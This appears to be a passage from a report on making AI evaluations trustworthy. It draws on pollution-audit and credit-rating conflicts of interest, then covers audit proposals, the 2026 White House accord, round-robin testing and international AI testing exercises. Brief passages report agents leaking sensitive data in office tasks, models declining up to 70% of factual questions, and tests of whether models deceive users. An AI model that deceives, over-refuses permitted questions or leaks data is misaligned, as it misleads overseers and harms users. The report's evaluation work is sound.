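1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
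4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups.

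Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants kept within the legal limit for airborne particles. They reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

A reading just under the limit keeps the plant out of trouble and looks less suspicious than a very low one. A rival could look for the same pattern just below the danger thresholds in AI safety reports. The pattern alone would not prove false reporting, though. The plants in the study might really have cut their pollution just enough to comply, and Duflo and colleagues could rule this out only because someone had measured the pollution again.

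The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and closed nearly 70% of the average gap between reported and measured pollution. Some false reporting continued, as auditors of plants under the reform still reported 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants in the reform than at plants that paid it directly, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. When the researchers subtracted the repeat measurements from the firms' readings, the difference within firms was similar in size, but they had too little data to rule out chance. A competitor assessing an AI evaluator should therefore read the terms of its contract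 rather than rely on its reputation.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues have reasons to think those readings were genuine.

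The plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most while the others had little reason to. An honest AI audit that carries no consequences might inform a rival without changing what the developer does.

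### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the four changes together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore measured their combined effect, but not how much each change contributed.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the parts would work alone. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business, and occasional repeat measurements may not be enough to deter them. If auditors are drawn at random but the fee is too low to pay for sampling, they will keep inventing numbers. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the auditor's work, the plant can still offer a bribe on top.

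Auditors in the reformed group were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, although they may have guessed that inaccurate auditors would lose work. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This comparison is not randomised, so the rise can be attributed to accuracy pay only if nothing else changed for the reformed plants at the same time.

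Fear of being checked seems to have mattered too. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated began reporting more accurately on plants under the old system, presumably because they realised they could now be checked there as well. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Higher pay alone is a weak explanation, since they estimate that doing the work properly added about $520 to the cost of an audit, while the average payment rose by only about $420.

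A fairly small share of repeat measurements can expose an auditor who cheats often. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a repeat, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits will have at least one of them checked with a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

In some ways an AI evaluation is easier to repeat than a pollution reading. Emissions vary from day to day, whereas a second team can test the same frozen version of a model, provided the developer really supplies it. Surprise tests are a different matter. The Gujarat auditors announced their visits in advance, so plants could run cleaner for a day, which the unannounced repeat visits prevented. An outside tester who needs the developer to switch on access would struggle to test a model without warning.

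Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to apply to AI testing. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, so agreement between them was a sensible test of honesty. Two AI testers who use the same poor harness will also agree, and a formula that rewards agreement would pay both in full even when they missed an ability. For claims that a model cannot do something, it would make more sense to pay the second team a bonus for anything it finds that the first team missed.

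Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But their trial is the best available evidence on auditors' incentives, because it combines random assignment with a separate measurement of the truth.

### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its competitor Standard and Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974, when it made the same switch. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses those four years to study what happens when an assessor starts taking money from the party it assesses.

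A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the rise.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The increase lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. It appeared only for bonds where S&P stood to earn larger fees or where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that conflicts of interest caused the increase.

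That pattern is their strongest evidence, because the better information S&P might have gained once borrowers became its customers would not obviously raise ratings specifically where the conflict was greatest. Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, though, nobody went back to measure true quality, in this case that of the bonds. S&P's ratings came to match those of an agency that already charged issuers, so they may have become too generous or may have been too harsh before.

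Investors may also prefer lenient ratings. Some regulations tie the capital that an investor must hold to a bond's rating, so an investor may welcome a high rating on a risky bond that pays well. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This fits Stahl and Strausz's theoretical result that a certifier paid by buyers has its own reasons to obscure quality. In AI, a customer who needs a safety certificate to satisfy a regulator could want a lenient auditor just as much as the developer does.

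The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings. It argues that this gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that higher-rated securities still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones around the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. That is a problem for a regulator that applies a fixed threshold, though an investor choosing between two bonds may need only the order.

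Paying the assessor in advance can weaken the link between the fee and the result. Duflo and colleagues recount that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment up front. An agency can then keep its fee after an unwelcome rating, although the issuer can still go elsewhere next time. They also cite research by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. An AI company could also separate the staff who test a model from those who sell it, but a rival would have to take the company's word that they were separate.

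### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators now

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did, but do not always pay them. METR, for example, reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay. Even when no fee is involved, a developer that dislikes one report can still decline to commission the next.

Contract terms matter as much as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders know that Anthropic and OpenAI had a say over METR's published text only because METR disclosed it.

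| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR's reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | The plant | A random draw | The developer, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Nobody, in the case of Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Access | Three scheduled visits a year | The same visits, plus unannounced repeats | A limited period with the model, plus information from the developer |
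| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public, after the developer's review |
| Cost of a false report | Loss of certificate, in principle | Lower pay from the second year, and perhaps loss of work | Mainly damage to reputation |

METR does better than Gujarat's pre-reform auditors on payment and publication. Its main weakness is that nobody routinely repeats its measurements on the same unreleased model. A second tester could repeat a fraction of the tasks, and would probably find little wrong with METR's work. The developer also still chooses the tester and controls its access, whereas Gujarat's reform stopped plants from choosing their auditors.

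The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, includes indicators of evaluator independence in its index. These grades may embarrass a company into offering evaluators better terms, but the company still decides what those terms are.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding review, which they call frontier AI auditing. The auditor would have secure access to non-public information and use it to verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditor could examine a model's internal workings, the training process, and records of how the company used its computing power, and could also interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

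That breadth is useful to a rival that suspects hidden capabilities, because records of computing use might show that the company had trained a stronger model than the one it presented.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at higher levels they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's statements.

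Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, which is the assurance a suspicious competitor wants. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and early trials. For now, an AAL-2 report could make a false claim harder to sustain, but a rival who suspects deliberate concealment would still have reason to doubt it.

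Several of the safeguards would address problems seen in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable report, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company had picked. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Since AI systems change quickly, a finding would lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer held.

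Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for auditors of public companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which is a useful penalty only if someone discovers bad audits. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator already had the power to strike auditors off, but it lacked regular repeat measurements to show which ones to strike off.

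The proposal is less definite about payment, saying that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration. Several of its contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would gain business if companies adopted the proposal. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the safeguards, since most of them would make these organisations' work more difficult.

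A rival would also see less than the company's own board. Auditors could give the full report to directors, executives and in some cases regulators, and give outsiders only a summary or a redacted version. Rivals would have to trust that the summary was faithful to the full report, so it would help if the auditor alone had the final say over its wording.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that includes a promise to use outside auditors. The commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding" in a phrase Duball quotes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,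 written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the move towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing advanced AI remain open.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

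The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the standards an auditor could hold them to are due, and they will write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No signatory appears to have publicly named its auditor by December 6.

The audits also cover less than a competitor might hope. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which describes controls meant to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that such controls work without checking any benchmark scores. None of the announced deadlines requires anyone to establish whether a developer has overstated or understated what its model can do.

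The accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) observes in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her examples include a firm that audits safety controls it helped the developer design, and an audit too narrow to cover the major risks that customers then mistake for a general endorsement.

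Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers. Gujarat's experience nevertheless supports her point and suggests a further problem. The rules there required qualifications, certificates and a change of auditor after three years, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Defining who may audit would improve on the accord but would still let the company choose and pay its auditor.

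Another working auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. He too has an interest in the outcome, but Duflo and colleagues found this kind of undercutting, with audits on sale for well below the cost of taking the measurements. Publishing a fee schedule, or at least the number of staff hours and test runs for each audit, would let outsiders see when a price was too low for a serious audit.

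Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body. Common standards would make audits of different companies easier to compare, and a common budget would make each auditor less dependent on the developer it audits. But the three companies would still share an interest in standards that all of them could pass. A smaller competitor or a foreign government would want to know who sat on the board and whether outsiders could propose tests.

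The US government also has a framework for testing models before release but has not published it. Keeping the test tasks secret can be justified, but secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on who runs the tests, what access they get and who decides whether to release the results. Rivals also cannot give a government credit for safeguards they are unable to read.

### Company fees, public money and a common pool

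There are serious arguments for letting companies pay their auditors. Skilled evaluators are scarce and expensive, and developers have the money to hire them at short notice. A company can also tell an auditor under contract things it would never publish. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under tight controls. They favour a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise and staff to keep up.

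Company fees can also fund regular retesting. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' association AICPA and the firm AIUC that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A publicly funded office with a fixed budget might struggle to offer this to every developer who wanted it.

The Gujarat results suggest that most of these advantages would remain if companies funded the audits but no company controlled where its own share went. Private firms did the audits under both systems. The reform changed who assigned the work and who paid the auditors, and it added a second measurement. AI developers could pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing so that small developers could afford to take part. An administrator would assign auditors from an accredited list and pay a second team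 to repeat some of the tests.

Someone would have to make the developers pay into the pool. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for theirs, and the regulator required the plants to accept the auditors assigned to them. A developer could leave a voluntary fund as soon as it received a bad report. There are also few organisations with the skill to test the most advanced AI models, and some of them already work closely with particular developers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Random assignment gives less protection when there are only three or four familiar organisations to choose from instead of about forty.

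Developers could reasonably object to admitting an auditor they had not chosen, especially one who might work for a competitor next. Waiting periods between jobs would help, as would allowing only a few members of the audit team to read the most sensitive material, and only on the company's premises. Random assignment need not delay a release, because an administrator could draw the auditor months in advance.

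Full public funding removes the commercial tie but can replace it with a political one. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US testing centre formerly called CAISI had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, even though the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration that has praised its country's AI companies stands to gain from flattering results for their models, and it may prefer harsh results when the centre tests Chinese models.

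When rivals are in different countries, a tester funded by either government would therefore face the same suspicion as one funded by either company. The rivals could instead draw up a list of testers together, let each side strike out the names it distrusts, pick at random from the rest, and pay the tester from a fund both contribute to. Commercial competitors could do the same. This would at least prevent a developer from choosing a lenient tester and its rival from hiring one to find fault.

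## Round-robin tests: many laboratories measuring the same thing

A tester that two rivals choose and pay for together has no reason to favour either of them, but it can still get the answer wrong. One way to check for errors is a round-robin test, in which several laboratories measure the same item separately and compare results. For AI, the item would be one frozen version of a model. Each rival could include a laboratory it trusts, so neither would have to rely on the other's.

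### Variation within and between laboratories

A laboratory that runs an AI evaluation twice will rarely get exactly the same score, because language models choose their words partly at random. In 2025, government institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 computer-security tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other model did so in 39. Averaging over more attempts reduces this within-laboratory variation.

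Results vary between laboratories for reasons that extra attempts cannot remove. One laboratory may cut off long answers, use a weaker harness, or accept "Answer: B" but fail to recognise "I would choose B". More attempts will make its average more stable, but the average will still be wrong.

A measured score is therefore the true score plus three errors:

$$\text{score} = \text{true score} + b + L + e$$

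Here $b$ is an error that every laboratory shares, $L$ is one laboratory's own error and $e$ is the chance error in a single run. Suppose $L$ and $e$ have standard deviations of $s_L$ and $s_r$, and $n$ laboratories make $m$ runs each. The typical error of their overall average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s_L^2}{n} + \frac{s_r^2}{nm}}$$

If $s_L$ is 4 percentage points, $s_r$ is 3, and the laboratories share no error, one laboratory with a single run is typically off by 5 points. With 100 runs, it is still typically off by 4. The average of ten laboratories with one run each is typically off by only 1.6 points, from a tenth as many runs. A margin of error that covers only chance variation within one laboratory can therefore make a result look far more certain than it is.

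### Scoring a laboratory

A proficiency test is a round-robin test used to assess the laboratories. The organiser withholds a reference answer from the laboratories, and each must submit its results before seeing anyone else's. Laboratories that analyse samples under the chemical-weapons treaty have to pass tests like this.

The simplest score compares a laboratory's error with a spread that the organiser has decided to allow:

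$$z = \frac{\text{result} - \text{reference}}{\text{allowed spread}}$$

By convention, a $z$ between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a $z$ of 3 or more in either direction is a failure. The $E_n$ number also takes account of how certain each side claimed to be:

$$E_n = \frac{\text{result} - \text{reference}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

Each $U$ is a 95% margin, roughly two standard errors. A laboratory passes if its $E_n$ lies between −1 and 1.

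Suppose four laboratories test the same model on the 200 faulty programs. The reference score is 70%, give or take 2 points, and the organiser allows a spread of 3 points.

| Laboratory | Score | Stated margin | $z$ | $E_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | ±2 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 74% | ±6 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| C | 74% | ±2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| D | 61% | ±9 | −3.00 | −0.98 |

B and C reported the same score, but C fails on $E_n$ because it claimed more precision than it had. D's score was much less accurate, but it narrowly passes because D stated an uncertainty of 9 points. D was honest about its uncertainty, but its result is of little use to a rival who needs to know whether the model is above 65%. A sensible organiser would publish both $E_n$ and $z$, and would fix the allowed spread before the test, because a spread of 10 points would also put D's $z$ well within the passing range.

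Finding a reference answer is harder for AI than for chemistry. A chemist can add a known amount of lead to a water sample, but nobody can give a language model a known amount of ability. The organiser could pay one laboratory to make an unusually thorough measurement. It could also use the median of all the results, but then a mistake that most laboratories make would become the reference. A third option is to send out a script, presented as a model, that repairs exactly 140 of the 200 programs. Any laboratory that reported a different number would have a fault in its harness or scoring. This would not test elicitation, though, because better instructions would not improve the script's results.

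### How national measurement institutes check one another

Countries need to trust one another's measurements to trade. In 1999, the International Committee for Weights and Measures drew up a mutual recognition arrangement, the CIPM MRA, under which national measurement institutes accept one another's certificates. NIST, the US institute, signed on October 14, 1999, according to its *Information about the International Comparisons Database*. China and Russia also take part. *CIPM MRA participants*, kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists 258 institutes. The Dominican Republic's institute signed in July 2026, according to BIPM.

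After signing, an institute must still declare each thing it can measure and how precisely, take part in scientific comparisons with institutes abroad, and submit its claims and quality system to peer review before those claims are recognized. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) explains that the names of the participants, the comparison reports and the accepted claims are all public. According to the OECD, the database holds more than 1,700 comparisons and 25,000 accepted claims.

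The most important exercises are key comparisons, which establish a reference value and show how far each institute's result lies from it. Only laboratories from member states, normally those on the relevant expert committee, can join worldwide comparisons. According to BIPM, other institutes take part in regional comparisons, which link to the worldwide reference value without changing it. AI testers could copy this structure. A few well-funded institutes could make the expensive measurement of a model, and smaller ones could compare their results with those of an institute that had taken part.

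The database includes a comparison of kilogram measurements, CCM.M-K8.2019. It was the first key comparison after metrologists redefined the kilogram in 2019, replacing a metal cylinder kept near Paris with a constant of physics. BIPM and the national institutes of the United States, China, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea each measured mass standards with their own apparatus. Their results did not agree closely enough for each country to rely on its own apparatus, so the institutes adopted a common value with a standard uncertainty of 20 millionths of a gram. They update it after further comparisons.

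An American official who distrusts the Chinese government can look up how far the Chinese institute's result lay from the reference value. But the institutes have two advantages that AI testing lacks. They agree on what a kilogram is, and an institute that wants other countries to accept its certificates has a strong reason to take part. So far, no AI developer or government has lost access to a foreign market because its testers stayed out of a comparison.

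### The AI institutes' joint exercises

The closest AI counterpart is a network of government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, so unlike the measurement arrangement, the network leaves out one side of the main international rivalry in AI.

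The network held three joint exercises up to July 2025, and two of its members later ran another by themselves.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024: mathematics, reading, languages | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025: safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia in one language each |
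| July 2025: agents, data leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025: agents, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open-weight models | UK, EU and Australia |
| January 2026: agents, data leaks | Three unnamed models | Singapore and South Korea, separately |

Dates refer to the exercise or to its first published results. Britain and the United States have also jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

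The first exercise came closest to a classic round robin. All three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. The US got 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, even though the US and Singapore had used the same eight examples. When the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found they had used different limits on answer length and different software for extracting the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

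Anyone who saw only Singapore's first result would have thought the model got 10% of the problems wrong, when the figure was closer to 4%. The correction shows that sharing code and transcripts can uncover a mistake quickly. But Singapore corrected its result after seeing the other results, and a proficiency test would have counted its first answer. The institutes discussed preregistration as a way to settle methods before future tests.

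They disagreed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text cannot answer. The UK's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the US's 82.7, on a scale of 0 to 100. The UK and the US gave margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Those margins are about the size of one standard error on a test with nearly 12,000 questions, so they need doubling for the $E_n$ formula:

$$E_n = \frac{82.7 - 73.3}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2}} = 9.4$$

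In a proficiency test, a value that far above 1 would mean that at least one laboratory had made a serious mistake or badly understated its uncertainty. Here the institutes had deliberately varied the instructions to see the effect. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two kept theirs basic. All three scores may be correct measurements of the same model under different conditions, and the stated margins don't account for the differences between those conditions.

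This affects how a rival should combine results. The US score is an outlier if the claim is about typical performance under simple instructions. But if the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, the rival should use the highest valid score, because averaging it with the scores from two weaker attempts would hide an ability that one laboratory had already found.

### Singapore and South Korea

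The exercise by Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools) would leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as registering a new employee or handling a refund. Each institute ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, in its own test environment. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives both sets of results.

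| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, South Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (large, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (small, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The two institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. If every run is treated as independent, Model A's two safety scores give an $E_n$ of about 1.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Singapore AISI attributes it to differences in the setup and in the harness around each agent. Both institutes' results would support a claim that Model A was safer than Model B, but only Singapore's would support a claim that Model A handled data safely more than half the time.

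Some of the closest agreement in the results is misleading. On another measure, which counted individual safety conditions such as not sending a password by email, Model C scored 64% in Singapore and 60% in South Korea. But Singapore's figure rests on 293 conditions and South Korea's on only 47. In 82% of the South Korean cases, the agent never reached the step at which it could have leaked anything. It also hit the step limit in 41 of its 110 runs there, and the institutes left such runs out of the scores.

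### Automated graders compared with people

Most large evaluations use a language model to grade answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If several laboratories use the same model, its mistakes become part of the shared error $b$. The joint exercises therefore compared automated grades with human ones.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages besides English and tested whether models would help with crime, breaches of privacy and similar harms. The automated grader's verdicts differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Most often, the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader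 had accepted the answer because of the warning.

Overall agreement can make such a grader look better than it is. People judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers to be unacceptable. The grader caught 41 of them and raised no false alarms, so it agreed with people 90% of the time while missing half of the bad answers. It caught 11 of the second model's 30 bad answers. The two models' failure rates were 10% and 3% according to the automated grades, but 20% and 7.5% according to the human ones.

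The human grades are not a perfect reference either. Some South Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the automated grader had decided, which may have made the two sets of grades agree more. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the automated grades off the annotators' main sheet.

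Two automated graders in that exercise judged everything an agent did on the way to its answer. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, with a range of 15% to 36% across languages, and the other about 28% of the time, with a range of 23% to 41%. In most languages the graders were too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models and tasks were different and agents are harder to judge.

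Singapore and South Korea tried to make grading easier by replacing broad questions with specific ones, such as whether the agent had disclosed any API keys in an email. They checked a tenth of the runs by hand and found that their grader disagreed with people on 6% to 7% of judgments about correctness and, in both countries, 18% of judgments about safety. Both institutes used the same grading model, so the matching rates may reflect a weakness in that model, which a third laboratory using it would probably have reproduced.

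*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells testers to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Like OpenAI's guide, it distinguishes between comparing models and finding out what one can do at its best, but it asks for identical scoring in both cases. It leaves most questions about agents to other documents, although agents had been the hardest to test in the network's own exercises. The network plans further guidance on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

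### Harness, provider and budget

Testers outside these exercises have also found that the setup can change a score by more than the gap between competing models. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive. When Epoch AI varied the wording and settings for one open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, so the differences could have been chance.

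The company that hosts a model can affect its scores as much as the harness does. Anyone may host an open-weight model, and Epoch AI got different scores for the same models from different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should think, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so the gaps partly reflect how reliable the hosts were. Even so, two laboratories that report the same model name may have tested systems that behave quite differently.

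Token limits can matter even more. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the limit in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. Two laboratories that both stopped at 10 million tokens might have agreed closely on a figure that was much too low.

The July 2025 exercise had found almost the opposite. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced hardly any extra successes, and Seah and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns below 1 million. One of the models used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model can make better use of extra tokens. A budget that was more than enough for last year's models may therefore be too small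 for this year's, and laboratories would do better to compare scores at several budgets than at one.

OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. An attacker might think that cheap, even though a 5% success rate looks reassuring.

The same exercise shows why laboratories should publish their full settings and data. The institutes varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures lowered the success rate of Model E and left Model F unaffected. UK AISI's summary of the exercise swaps the two models. Anyone who relied on the summary alone could have chosen a temperature that lowered a model's success rate.

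### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own safety tests and relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

A competitor has no reason to be lenient, which removes the main worry about auditors who depend on the developer, but it does have a reason to be harsh. Publishing at the same time probably restrained both companies, since either could have answered an unfair test with one of its own. The choice of scoring rule could still favour one company's models. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made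 more mistakes. The Claude models' caution lowers their scores if only correct answers count, but helps them if errors are penalised heavily.

The exchange was not a full round robin, because the companies did not run a common set of tests. If they had, a reader could have measured how much a model gains from being tested by its own developer. Suppose companies X and Y run the same tasks, and X finds that its model beats Y's by 6 points while Y finds that its own model wins by 2. X's lead differs by 8 points between the two laboratories, much as the results of drug makers' trials of the same two drugs differed with the sponsor. If both companies favour their own models equally, X's real lead is about 2 points. The exchange also concentrated on how models behave, such as whether they deceive users or assist with misuse, so it did little to verify claims about what they can do.

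### Errors that every laboratory shares

Agreement between laboratories shows that they can reproduce a result, but a shared flaw in the test will give all of them the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, ten laboratories with one run each were typically off by 1.6 points. If the benchmark itself adds an error of 5 points, they will be off by about 5.2, and a hundred laboratories will still be off by 5.0. Their scores will agree as well as before, because the shared error shifts them all by the same amount. The $z$ and $E_n$ scores will not reveal this error if the reference comes from the same benchmark.

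The cybersecurity tests of July 2025 could easily have had this problem. All three institutes ran the harder benchmark using an implementation that CAISI wrote. Across the two benchmarks, agents ran into faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but UK AISI acknowledges that the faults may have lowered the scores.

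Contamination can raise every laboratory's score. Rivals can reduce the risk of a shared error by having two teams write separate tests of the same claim, and by reading a sample of the model's work as well as comparing total scores. If results on the two tests differ, the rivals will have to find out which test is at fault, and adding more laboratories will not help.

The AI exercises so far did not try to grade the laboratories. UK AISI says the third was mainly meant to understand problems of method, and that test results and model capabilities were secondary. The organisers set no reference score or pass mark, and in the cybersecurity tests each institute varied different settings after a common baseline. These were reasonable choices for a young field where laboratories needed to be able to admit mistakes to one another. But a government that took part can't cite the exercises as proof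 that its testers are competent, and a rival has no published record of which institutes get the right answer when they work alone.

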